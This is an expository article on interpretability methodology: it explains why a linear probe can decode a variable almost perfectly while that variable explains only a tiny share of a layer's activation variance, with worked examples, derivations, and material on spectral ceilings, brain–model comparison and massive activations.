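# Linear decoding of neural network activations when little variance is explained

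## Linear decoding and where it came from

Linear decoding is a method for reading information from the internal activity of a neural network. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the numbers one layer produces for each, and fits a linear map (a weighted sum plus a constant) from those numbers to some property of the input, such as the speaker's identity, a word's position in a sentence, or the size of a number. If the map also predicts the property for inputs not used in the fitting, the layer's activity contains information about it. Cognitive neuroscientists developed the method on brain recordings in the early 2000s. Machine learning researchers adopted it around 2016, mostly under the name "probing", and now routinely use it to examine language, speech and vision models.

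A property can be easy to read out in this way and still account for only a few per cent of the variation in the layer's activity. An example with four inputs shows how both can be true.

### Variance and R² in a small example

An activation vector is the list of numbers, one per unit, that a layer of a network produces for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word) in networks that process text token by token. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but the example here uses a layer with only two, in an imaginary network that processes short sentences. Every sentence mentions either the number 3 or 5 and is in English or French.

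| Sentence | Number mentioned | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| French | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| English | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| French | 5 | 5 | 24 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The number mentioned has a mean of 4 and always lies 1 away from it, so its variance is 1. Unit 1 copies the number, so it has the same variance. Unit 2 depends on the language. Its mean is 17 and every value lies 7 away from it, so its variance is 49. The variances of the units add up to a total activation variance of 50.

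R² grades a prediction against this spread. Someone who knows nothing about a particular sentence does best, in terms of squared error, by guessing the mean, and the average squared error of that guess is the variance. R² is the fraction of that error which a prediction removes:

R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than the mean. On new data, it can be negative if the fitted map predicts worse than the mean does.

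### Two directions of fitting

A decoder is a fitted linear map from activations to a variable. In the example, the best decoder for the number gives unit 1 a weight of 1 and unit 2 a weight of 0. It makes no errors, so its R², the decoding score, is 1.

An encoding map goes in the other direction, predicting the activations from the variable. Its best prediction is the vector (3, 17) when the sentence mentions a 3, and (5, 17) when it mentions a 5. These predictions are always exact for unit 1 and off by 7 for unit 2. The average squared error, summed over both units, is 49, and the total variance is 50, so R² is 1 − 49/50, or 2%. This is the explained share. The residual is the part of the activations that the encoding map misses, which here is the swing of 7 up or down in unit 2.

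So the same four vectors yield a decoding score of 100% and an explained share of 2%, and both fits are correct. The decoding score is the fraction of the number's variance that the decoder predicts, while the explained share is the fraction of the layer's total variance that the number accounts for. If unit 2 swung by 70 instead of 7, the explained share would fall to about 0.02% and the decoding score would stay at 100%.

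Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, distinguish decoding from encoding by what each measures. A decoder tests whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, without accounting for other sources of variance. An encoding map measures how much of the variance in the activations a feature explains, either in one unit or across the layer. They recommend encoding for comparing rival descriptions of a layer, since two sets of features may be equally decodable while one explains much more of the activity. They also warn that a richer set of features will usually explain more variance, even when it teaches very little about the network, as a list of every letter in every word almost certainly would compared with a set of syntactic labels.

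Decoding scores are a poor guide to how much each feature contributes to the activations, because a feature that is harder to decode may contribute more. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on wav2vec2, a speech model with 768 units per layer. At the best layer for each, they recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy that gives each class equal weight) and the speech sound being uttered with 70.3%. These scores don't show that the layers have more to do with speakers than with sounds, because they don't measure contribution to the activations on a common scale. To compare contributions, Shen and colleagues fit an encoding map from all the features together, remove one feature, refit, and measure how much the error grows.

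Terminology varies between papers. A decoder is also called a linear probe, decoding probe or decoding model, and an encoding map is also called an encoder, encoding probe or encoding model.

### From brain scans to probes

Both directions come from the study of the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, and records a signal from each of many thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. The classical analysis tested voxels one at a time, usually after smoothing the image, which treats fine differences between neighbouring voxels as noise. Multivariate pattern analysis kept those differences and analysed many voxels together. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues published a founding study of the distributed and overlapping patterns that faces and objects evoke in the temporal lobe. Cox and Savoy applied classifiers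 to patterns in the visual cortex in 2003, under the label "brain reading", and in 2005 Kamitani and Tong decoded the orientation of the striped patterns that people were looking at.

The review *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives a statistical reason for the appeal of decoders. Nearby voxels share much of their noise, so a decoder can use one voxel to cancel the noise in another. Researchers also test decoders on independent data, so a wrong assumption in the model lowers the score instead of producing a false discovery.

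Encoding models of brain scans became prominent a few years later. In 2008, Mitchell and colleagues described nouns by their semantic properties and predicted the brain activity that new nouns would evoke. The same year, Kay and colleagues predicted the activity evoked by natural photographs and used the predictions to identify which picture a person had seen. Inverting a fitted encoding model to read values back out later became a separate technique. Researchers chose the features for early encoding models by hand. As *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) recounts, they have since moved to features taken from the layers of language models, which predict activity in fMRI, magnetoencephalography and recordings from inside the skull. These features improve prediction, but a language model's layer captures so many aspects of language at once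 that a good fit doesn't show which of them the brain signal follows.

Researchers chose linear maps largely for practical reasons. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond linear regression* that researchers could fit them with standard statistics, little data and modest computing power. There was also a theoretical concern that a flexible nonlinear map can turn one set of features into another, which undermines any comparison between them. A linear map is less able to do this. In addition, a weighted sum is roughly what a single neuron could compute from its inputs, so a downstream region could pick up in one step the information that a linear decoder can read. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit". Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues are not convinced that these arguments hold in general, and think the choice of map should depend on the goal of the study.

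The method reached artificial networks in 2016, when several groups independently began training classifiers on network activations. Alain and Bengio called theirs "linear classifier probes" and found that object categories become steadily easier to separate with a linear map in the deeper layers of image-recognition networks. Adi and colleagues used the approach on the vectors that networks produce for whole sentences. Neuroscientists used both decoding and encoding, but researchers studying artificial networks mainly adopted decoding. In 2021, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky reported that the vast majority of probes for artificial networks were still decoders. When Shen and colleagues proposed their encoding probe in 2026, they presented it as a reversal of the usual direction and credited neuroscience with the idea. A researcher who fits only a decoder never learns how much variance is explained,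 so the share may be low in many published successes without anyone having computed it.

Linear decoders have worked well on large language models. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) surveys several successes, including steering a model's behaviour with directions found by probes. It calls these results largely descriptive, because they show that linear readout works in deep nonlinear networks but don't explain why.

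### What a good fit licenses

Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that successful decoding shows that a brain region contains particular information in a format the decoder can use, but doesn't explain how the information got there. In their words, decoding "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

How much a decoder's success reveals about the format depends on the test data. Suppose a decoder can tell from brain activity whether a person is looking at a particular photograph of a cat or a particular photograph of a dog. It would succeed on new recordings of the same two photographs even if the recordings came from the retina, because any two different pictures produce different patterns there. Adding more photographs does not help if the same ones are used for training and testing, because a decoder with one weight per response channel can fit many individual pictures. Only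 success on new cats and dogs supports the claim that the region separates the two categories. Likewise, if the sentences used to test a decoder on a network are near copies of the training sentences, a high decoding score is weak evidence that the layer has a general code for the variable.

A sufficiently flexible decoder could recover object categories from the retina, or from the first layer of a network, because information present at a late stage of processing must already have been present, in some form, at the earlier stages it came through. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky therefore see the simplicity of the map as part of the finding. A linear decoder's success is informative because the decoder might well have failed. But its success doesn't show that the rest of the network reads out the variable in the same way, since most transformations between layers are nonlinear. Determining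 whether the network uses the variable at all requires an intervention.

The decoder's weights can also mislead. Suppose unit 1 instead carries the sum of the number and the language signal, so that its four values are 13, 27, 15 and 29, while unit 2 stays the same. The decoder now has to subtract unit 2 from unit 1 to recover the number. It therefore gives unit 2 a weight of −1, equal in size to unit 1's weight, although unit 2 alone contains no information about the number. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same effect in voxels that contain only noise, and their simplest remedy is to interpret the model's accuracy, not its weights. However, the score does not show how the information is distributed across the units, which Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, count among the things a linear decoding analysis discards.

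Kriegeskorte and Douglas regard the direction of fitting as a technical matter when the aim is only to show that information is present. An encoding model that reliably explains 2% of the variance shows this as well as a decoder does. But 2% is very weak evidence for a theory of what the region computes. Even a much larger figure may be weak evidence, because a bad model can explain a significant amount of variance, particularly if it has many fitted parameters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call treating such a result as evidence for the model the single-model-significance fallacy, and ask researchers to compare several models by the proportion of the explainable variance that each one captures. It is also a mistake to credit the fit to the model's particular features, because different sets of features can span the same space, and without further assumptions about the weights they will all fit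 equally well.

### What is different in a network

The word "explainable" in that advice matters for brain data because part of the variance in a scan is measurement noise, which no model of the stimulus could predict. Neuroscientists usually estimate how reliable the data are and judge a model against the resulting noise ceiling, the best score that the noise allows. An encoding model that explains 2% of the raw variance in a voxel might therefore be poor, or it might be close to the ceiling.

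Artificial networks are far easier to study than brains. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that researchers can observe every unit at once under any condition and alter activity or connections as they choose, which neuroscientists cannot do even in the simplest animals. The number of inputs is limited mainly by time and computing budget. Once training-time randomness such as dropout (the random silencing of units) is off, the same input gives the same activation vector every time, apart from negligible rounding differences. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that many interpretability methods in neuroscience have to use limited samples carefully to overcome noise, a problem that does not arise in artificial networks.

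This changes the meaning of the residual. If the swing of 7 in unit 2 had appeared in a brain scan, it might have come from the language of the sentence, a head movement or the scanner, and only repeated presentations of the same sentence could help to tell these apart. A network has no such noise to average away, because the input determines whatever the encoding map leaves over. Most of it will be properties of the input that the researcher did not include in the map, along with any nonlinear effect of the chosen variable. Lindsay concludes that people who study networks lack an explanation available to neuroscientists, who can attribute an unexplained result to an unrecorded brain region or a shift in the animal's state.

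In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a small language model on artificial sentences generated by fixed rules from a tree of hidden symbols, so they knew all 63 variables behind each sentence, including the 32 visible tokens. They then fitted an encoding map from all 63 variables to the activations, but a residual remained. It had to consist of effects that depend on combinations of the variables, because it could not be measurement noise and was by construction uncorrelated with each variable. They also measured how similar the activations were at different positions in a sentence. The codes of the variables they had singled out in advance accounted for 55 to 95% of the similarity, and most of the rest came from the residual. This shows that the residual had structure, since independent noise at each position would have contributed nothing on average.

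When a network processes real text or speech, nobody has a full list of the variables involved. In a typical result, a decoder fitted to one chosen variable predicts it almost perfectly on new inputs, but the encoding map for the same variable explains, say, 2% of the activation variance. The other 98% is not noise, because the network also computed it from its input. This leaves open what such a result shows about the network.

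## Scoring the fit in both directions

The decoding score and the explained share both follow from one way of writing the activations. Take a variable z, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and subtract each unit's mean from its activations. The activation vector is then

x = a z + e

The pattern vector a gives the average change in each unit when z rises by 1, and e is the residual. Any network's activations can be split this way by setting each entry of a to the corresponding unit's covariance with z. The residual is then uncorrelated with z, though it can still depend on z nonlinearly.

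The total covariance matrix C has the variance of each unit on its diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere. The residual covariance matrix S contains the same quantities for the residual e. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal, so tr C is the total activation variance and tr S is the residual variance.

### The explained share

The encoding map predicts a z. Since z has variance 1, the variance of this prediction, summed over units, is |a|², the sum of the squared entries of a. The prediction and the residual are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total: tr C = |a|² + tr S. Therefore

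explained share = |a|² / (|a|² + tr S)

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove the same formula for several variables at once in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, with a matrix in place of *a*. The residual affects the share only through its total, so its direction relative to the pattern vector makes no difference.

### The decoding score

If w is the list of a decoder's weights, its output is

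wᵀx = (wᵀa) z + wᵀe

where wᵀa means the sum of the products of matching entries. The output is therefore z multiplied by a number g = wᵀa, plus interference from the residual. The interference has variance wᵀSw, so the average squared error of the decoder is

(1 − g)² + wᵀSw

To find the best weights, we first minimize the interference with g held fixed. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g² ≤ (wᵀSw)(aᵀS⁻¹a), so the interference is at least g²/q, where q = aᵀS⁻¹a. Weights proportional to S⁻¹a reach this minimum.

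It remains to choose g. The error (1 − g)² + g²/q is smallest at g = q/(1 + q), where it equals 1/(1 + q). Since z has variance 1,

best decoding score = 1 − 1/(1 + q) = q / (1 + q)

The quantity q is a signal-to-noise ratio, with the residual as the noise. If the residuals of different units are uncorrelated, q is the sum over units of each unit's squared pattern entry divided by its residual variance. A unit that barely responds to z can still contribute a lot if its residual variance is small enough. If the pattern vector has any component in a direction with no residual variance, q is infinite and the score is 1. This happened in the earlier four-sentence example, where unit 1 copied the number exactly.

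These are the scores for unlimited data. A decoder fitted to a finite sample will do somewhat worse on new inputs.

### Why the decoding score is never the lower one

The comparison is easy if we write the decoding score in terms of the total covariance, C = aaᵀ + S. Multiplying S⁻¹a by C gives (q + 1)a, so C⁻¹a = S⁻¹a/(1 + q). The decoding score, q/(1 + q), therefore equals aᵀC⁻¹a.

The remaining steps use principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without being correlated with each other. Call the variance along the largest of them λmax. Computing aᵀC⁻¹a amounts to splitting a into its parts along the principal components, squaring each part, dividing it by the variance of that component and adding up the results. Dividing by λmax every time can only lower the sum, so aᵀC⁻¹a is at least |a|²/λmax. And λmax cannot exceed tr C, which is the sum of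 the variances of all the components. Altogether:

decoding score = aᵀC⁻¹a ≥ |a|²/λmax ≥ |a|²/tr C = explained share

A share of 60% therefore guarantees a decoding score of at least 0.6, while a share of 2% guarantees only 0.02 and doesn't limit how high the score can be. The inequality also means that if the best linear decoder scores 0.05, the variable linearly accounts for at most 5% of the variance.

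Kutluozen and colleagues give an example in which the two scores differ as much as possible. Some coordinates copy k uncorrelated variables, each with variance 1, and M other coordinates carry unrelated variation, each with variance s². The decoding score is 1 because the decoder can give the M coordinates zero weight. The explained share is k/(k + s²M), which approaches zero as M grows.

The share of variance explained and the decoding score can differ greatly even when the layer doesn't contain a perfect copy of the variable. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions with uncorrelated residuals of variance 1, and a pattern vector with |a|² = 10. The share is 10/4,106, or 0.24%, but q is 10, so the decoding score is 10/11, or 0.91. The share is much lower because it counts the residual in all 4,096 dimensions, while the decoding score depends only on the residual along one direction.

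In another layer, |a|² is still 10, but the pattern vector lies along a direction with residual variance 100. The other directions have a total residual variance of 90, uncorrelated with the first. The explained share is now 10/200, or 5%, about twenty times the 0.24% in the first layer. But q is only 10/100, so the decoding score falls to 0.09 and the variable is almost unreadable. Ranking variables from different layers by explained share can therefore give nearly the opposite order to ranking them by how well a linear decoder recovers them.

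### The spectral ceiling

In the layer with 4,096 dimensions, a share of 0.24% is close to the most that any single variable could explain. A decoding score cannot exceed 1, so by the inequality |a|² cannot exceed λmax. One variable's share therefore cannot exceed λmax/tr C, the fraction of the total variance that lies along the first principal component. In this layer, that component has variance 11 out of 4,106, so the limit is 0.27%.

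Kutluozen and colleagues prove the general version. An encoding map from r variables can only produce predictions within an r-dimensional subspace. The variance of the predictions there cannot exceed the variance of the activations in the same subspace, since the residual is uncorrelated with the predictions and can only add to it. By a theorem of Ky Fan, no r-dimensional subspace contains more variance than the one spanned by the top r principal components. Therefore

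explained share ≤ (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / tr C

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the principal components in descending order. Call the right-hand side the spectral ceiling. It depends only on the spectrum of the activations, meaning the list of these variances, and on r.

Constant or redundant variables do not count toward r. In one of the image datasets that Kutluozen and colleagues made, for example, 12 of the 32 stored variables were constants. But a single categorical variable can count many times. If it has a separate pattern for each of 32 possible symbols, then r = 31, because the 32 indicator values always add up to 1, which makes one of them redundant.

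| Layer | Explained share | Spectral ceiling | Decoding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 dimensions, residual variance 1 in each | 0.24% | 0.27% | 0.91 |
| Residual variance 100 along the pattern, 90 elsewhere | 5% | 55% | 0.09 |
| Four-sentence example | 2% | 98% | 1 |

For a single variable, the share divided by the spectral ceiling is |a|²/λmax. This is the middle term of the inequality, so it is a tighter lower bound on the decoding score than the share itself. In the first two rows, the bound equals the decoding score because the pattern vector lies along the first principal component. In the four-sentence example, the decoder is perfect even though the share is only about 2% of the ceiling.

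A variable can have a small raw share for two reasons. The layer's variance may be spread over thousands of directions, so that every variable has a tiny share, including the one with the largest effect. Or another variable may take up nearly all the variance, as the language of the sentence does in the four-sentence layer. Comparing the share with its spectral ceiling distinguishes these cases. It can also remove an apparent difference between networks. On photographs of faces, Kutluozen and colleagues found shares of 19.2% and 17.0% for the same attributes in two vision transformers, but both were 28% of their respective ceilings.

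A fit usually can't reach the spectral ceiling, because its predictions would have to lie within the top r components and its residual would have to have no variance there. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore report the ratio alongside the raw share rather than in place of it. They also warn that sampling error can push the ratio above 1 on held-out data.

### A trained network with known variables

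Invented covariances show what is possible, but not what trained networks do. Cagnetta and Acevedo could compare the two scores in their language model because they trained it on artificial sentences and knew every variable behind each sentence. The rules that generate a sentence replace a single root symbol with a pair of symbols, then each of those with another pair, and so on for five levels, down to the tokens. Each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol has eight replacement rules. No pair can come from two different symbols, so a sentence's tokens determine the full tree behind it.

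The model is a five-block transformer with 768-dimensional activations, trained to predict the next token. Training made four passes over about 268 million sentences. The final loss was within 0.033 nats (units of information, each about 1.44 bits) per sentence of the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, so the network had learned the rules almost completely.

Cagnetta and Acevedo's encoding map from all 63 variables has one pattern vector per variable and symbol, and they fit it separately for every layer and every position in the sentence. The strength of a variable's code is the variance of its own contribution to the prediction, divided by the total activation variance. This joint fit gives different results from fitting an encoding map to one variable alone, because neighbouring variables in the tree are correlated. If the activations encode only the first token, for example, they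 are also correlated with the parent symbol that produced it. A decoder for the parent then has some success, and an encoding map fitted only to the parent explains some variance. In the joint fit, the parent's code has strength zero, because the token accounts for all the variance that the parent could explain. They found that decoders recover 11 to 23% of a parent's variance wherever the network encodes its children.

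The correlations also mean that the individual strengths need not add up to the variance all the variables explain together. At position 15 in the second layer, the strengths sum to 77.4%, while the joint fit explains 80.5%.

The two scores differ most clearly for a variable three levels above the tokens, which governs the first eight tokens of the sentence. In the third layer, its code has a strength of 82.5% at position 8, where its span ends and the network can determine it. The strength falls to 71% and 42% at the next two positions, and is between 7 and 14% at positions 12 to 15. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that a decoder can read this variable almost perfectly (R² ≈ 1) while its code explains no more than about 10% of the activation variance. They attribute this to the code occupying "directions of its own". In the formula, this means the residual has almost no variance in some direction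 along which the pattern vectors vary, so q is very large.

A small strength may be spurious. A code that is pure noise still explains a fraction (v − 1)/P of the residual variance, where v is the number of symbols and P is the number of sentences in the fit. With 32 symbols and the 262,144 sentences that Cagnetta and Acevedo used, this is about 0.01%. With 1,000 sentences, it would be 3%, as large as some of the shares people report. Reducing the sample fourfold should multiply a spurious strength by four and leave a real one unchanged, so they only report strengths that change by less than a factor of two.

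The result comes from one artificial grammar and one training run. It shows that training can produce a nearly perfect decoding score with a small share of variance explained, but not how common this is in networks trained on ordinary text.

### Two-way scoring in model–brain comparison

Reporting the fit in both directions owes much to a recent argument about models of vision. Researchers had long judged artificial networks as models of the visual system by how well their activations predict neurons' responses. Kohitij Kar, quoted in York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), describes this as testing in only one direction. If a network resembles the brain, neural activity should also predict the network's activations.

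Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, call the usual measure forward predictivity and introduce reverse predictivity, which measures how well neural responses predict a model's units. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), the recordings came from 288 sites in two animals, which viewed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. Models that explained about 50% of the variance in neural responses often contained units that could not be predicted from the neurons. Exame also reports that some changes that improved the forward score, such as giving the model more capacity, worsened the reverse score.

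As a control, Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's responses from the other's and found that this worked equally well in both directions. They conclude that the asymmetry between models and brains reflects a real mismatch. The control shows that the method doesn't produce an asymmetry for every pair of systems. But it compares only recording sites with each other, and the reverse score for a model also depends on the model's spectrum. A few hundred sites can span only a few hundred dimensions, so a layer whose variance is spread over many more will have a low spectral ceiling, however brain-like it is. Muzellec and Kar themselves list the dimensionality of the features among the influences on the score.

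An experiment by Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, supports the view that the spectrum partly determines reverse predictivity. They trained versions of one image model with a penalty that made the variances of successive principal components fall off faster, which concentrates the variance in fewer directions. In the models with the steepest spectra, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%, although training used no neural data. Forward predictivity fell. As they acknowledge, the penalty probably changed other things about the models too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the spectrum as the cause.

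If the neurons are replaced with a variable chosen by the researcher, reverse predictivity becomes the explained share, which is how Kutluozen and colleagues use the term. The inequality between the scores does not carry over to brain comparisons because it applies to one variable at a time. If a layer has a single unit that copies one of two uncorrelated variables, the two variables together explain 100% of the layer's variance, but their decoding scores are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Kostousov and colleagues also found higher reverse than forward predictivity in practice. Among the 20% of units that the neurons predicted best, reverse predictivity reached 45% in the models with the steepest spectra, while forward predictivity was 37%.

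### What "explained variance" can mean

Kostousov and colleagues score each unit separately and then average the scores, whereas the explained share sums the explained variance and the total variance over units before dividing. Both measures are called explained variance, but they can differ widely. In the four-sentence example, the encoding map explains 100% of the variance in unit 1 and 0% in unit 2, so the mean of the two ratios is 50%, while the ratio of the sums is 2%.

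| Formula, applied to the same encoding map | Result |
|---|---|
| Explained variance summed over units, divided by total variance | 2% |
| Mean of each unit's R² | 50% |
| Ratio of sums, without subtracting the mean activation | 86% |

Standardising the units, by rescaling each to variance 1 before the fit, also gives 50%, because it weights every unit equally, as averaging the ratios does. The last row shows the score when a researcher forgets to subtract the mean. The average squared error is still 49, but the formula now divides it by the average squared length of the activation vectors, which is 355. Most of the resulting 86% comes from predicting the mean, since guessing (4, 17) for every sentence would score almost exactly the same.

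Averaging R² over units can also lower the figure. In the 4,096-dimensional layer, if the whole pattern falls on one unit, that unit has an R² of 0.91 and the others have 0, so the mean is 0.02%. If the pattern spreads evenly over the units, the mean is 0.24%, the same as the ratio of sums, though the decoding score is 0.91 in both cases.

Whitening is a more drastic rescaling that gives every principal component variance 1. In whitened coordinates the total variance is the number of dimensions d, and the squared length of the pattern vector is aᵀC⁻¹a. The explained share of one variable becomes its decoding score divided by d, so it no longer adds information about how much the variable moves the activations. On features from one vision transformer, Kutluozen and colleagues found that standardising each dimension left the share essentially unchanged, whereas full whitening reduced it from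 18% to about 1%. With ordinary least squares, the decoding score is the same in all these coordinates, because the decoder's weights can undo any invertible linear rescaling. Ridge regression penalises the large weights needed to read from low-variance directions, so with ridge the choice of coordinates affects both scores.

Some studies report the squared correlation between predicted and actual values instead of R². The two are equal for a least-squares fit on its own training data, but generally not on new data, because errors of scale and offset don't affect correlation. If every prediction is twice as far from the mean as the actual value, in the same direction, the squared correlation is 1 but R² is 0. Kostousov and colleagues use squared correlations and also correct them for the unreliability of the neural recordings, which raises the figures, so their percentages are not directly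 comparable with an uncorrected share of variance explained.

The score also depends on whether the explained fraction is averaged over inputs or computed from totals. Suppose nine activation vectors each lie at a squared distance of 10 from the mean, and a reconstruction misses each by a squared error of 1. The tenth vector lies at a squared distance of 100, and the reconstruction does no better there than the mean. Averaging the explained fraction over the ten inputs gives 81%. One minus the ratio of summed errors to summed distances gives 43%, because the outlier accounts for more than half of the total variance.

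An informal comparison on Pythia-70M, a small language model, shows how much the choice of formula can affect the variance explained. A researcher compared K-means clustering, which replaces each activation vector with the average of its group, with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each vector from a handful of learned directions. At first, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only autoencoders using more than 100 directions per vector could match. But the clustering figures came from a non-standard formula. The standard one gave 72 to 87%, about level with basic autoencoders and below the better ones. The calculation also left out subtracting the mean, though this hardly changed the result. Another person trying to reproduce the clustering result got 60% with their own formula and 72% with the original one. That difference of 12 percentage points, due to the formula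 alone, is several times larger than many of the shares of variance that researchers report for a single variable.

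## Accounting for the unexplained variance

An encoding map may explain 2% of the activation variance because training gave another feature more variance, because a few coordinates have values so large that they outweigh the rest, or because the layer contains many variables that the researcher left out. Each explanation requires a different check and changes how the 2% should be interpreted.

### Features with equal roles and unequal variance

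A network can give one feature far more variance than another that it uses in the same way. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) demonstrates this with a four-layer network trained to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature is the value of one particular input. The hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The remaining 27 inputs are irrelevant. After training, the network reported both features perfectly on new lists.

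In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy property in the experiment explains over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard one only about 5%. The network computes each output from this layer in one linear step, so a linear readout can recover the hard property without mistakes from about 5% of the variance. The network's answers also depend on this 5%. When Lampinen and colleagues added multiples of the hard property's pattern vector to the activations, the network's answers about that property flipped, while its answers about the easy one stayed the same unless the change was extremely large.

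Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy property almost at once, but the variance explained by that property kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard property. Training on the hard property first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

The rest of the gap has to do with the various intermediate results a network can use to compute a hard property, such as whether two particular inputs are both on. These results also take up variance. To include them, Lampinen and colleagues fitted an encoding map with a separate indicator for every combination of the relevant inputs (16 combinations for four inputs), which can capture any function of those inputs. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both properties together, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard one first. In the latter networks,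 part of the variance that the hard property didn't explain was therefore other information about the same four inputs.

Features that were present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of the difference arises because a binary feature present in a fraction p of inputs has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. Even if both moved the activations by the same distance, the rare feature would contribute only about a third as much variance.

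Lampinen and colleagues found related biases in transformers, where features generally explained more variance if the model had to output them earlier or if they had many possible values. The identity of a sentence's subject, for example, explained much more than whether the subject was singular or plural. But the direction of the bias varies. When the simple networks were trained with dropout and Adam, a common training algorithm, hard features explained slightly more variance than easy ones. In image networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, an object's shape explained the most variance, although the networks learned shape more slowly than colour or texture. A small share of the variance is therefore weak evidence that a feature is complex or that the network learned it late.

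These differences affect any method that treats variance as a measure of importance. For example, a plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that differed in the easy property, but it showed almost no trace of the hard one. Someone looking at the plot could conclude that the network's computation is much simpler than it is. Regression onto the activations has the same bias. A theory of the layer based only on the easy property would explain about ten times as much variance as one based only on the hard property, though each would describe half of the task.

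Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Lampinen and colleagues report that, by this measure, networks trained on both the easy and the hard property were very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In some comparisons, networks trained only on hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

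The same problem affects noise ceilings in neuroscience. Researchers often estimate the ceiling by using one individual's brain activity to predict another's. But two individuals may compute the same feature in ways that don't map linearly onto each other. Any activity that a linear map misses then counts as noise, though it may be important to the computation.

If a stronger feature accounts for most of the variance, the decoded variable's small share is not evidence that the network uses it less. To check for such a feature, researchers can add likely candidates to the encoding map, starting with features that are simple, frequent or have many possible values.

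### Coordinates with very large values

In many transformers, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, so most of the variance has little to do with the content of the text. *BERT Busters* (2021) isolated such "outlier dimensions" in BERT, an early language model, and its relatives. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters but significantly disrupted performance. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described similar values in large language models and called them massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) restates their definition, under which a model has massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude.

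These values occur in fixed coordinates, often on the first token or punctuation, and hardly depend on the rest of the input. Setting them to zero severely damages the model, but replacing them with their average does little harm. Their variance therefore comes mostly from the difference between the few tokens that have them and the many that don't.

Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. If the layer has 4,095 other coordinates with variance 1 each, this coordinate holds 71% of the total variance. A variable that explains 5% of the variance in the other coordinates then explains only 1.5% of the total, even though the large coordinate doesn't affect the variable's decoding score.

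Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block. The block produces them when that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the resulting activation vector points in nearly the same direction for different inputs and barely changes over the following middle layers. The large values therefore add variance along a single direction, which becomes the first principal component.

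Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this component in the middle layers of ten language models and found that it held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w is the fraction of variance along the component, then

explained share = w × (share along the component) + (1 − w) × (share of the rest)

For a variable unrelated to the first component, only the second term remains. The table applies the formula to some of their measurements, for a hypothetical variable that explains 20% of the remaining variance.

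| Model | Variance along the first component | Explained share of the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 4.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.02% |

A good overall fit can be just as misleading. The sparse autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. They reconstructed the first component almost exactly but missed 33% of the variance outside it.

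Comparisons between layers can also be misleading. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component held 93 to 94% of the variance in layers 3 and 12, but only 11% in the final layer. If a variable explained the same fraction of the remaining variance in every layer, its share of the total variance would still grow more than twelvefold between layer 12 and the final layer.

Large values can also raise the share of variance that a variable explains. Suppose that in the example above the value of 1,000 always falls on the first token of a 100-token text, and the variable is the token's position, from 1 to 100. Position has a squared correlation of about 0.03 with being the first token, so it explains about 3% of the variance in the large coordinate. It therefore explains 2.1% of the total variance, even if no other coordinate contains any information about position.

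### Finding and correcting for them

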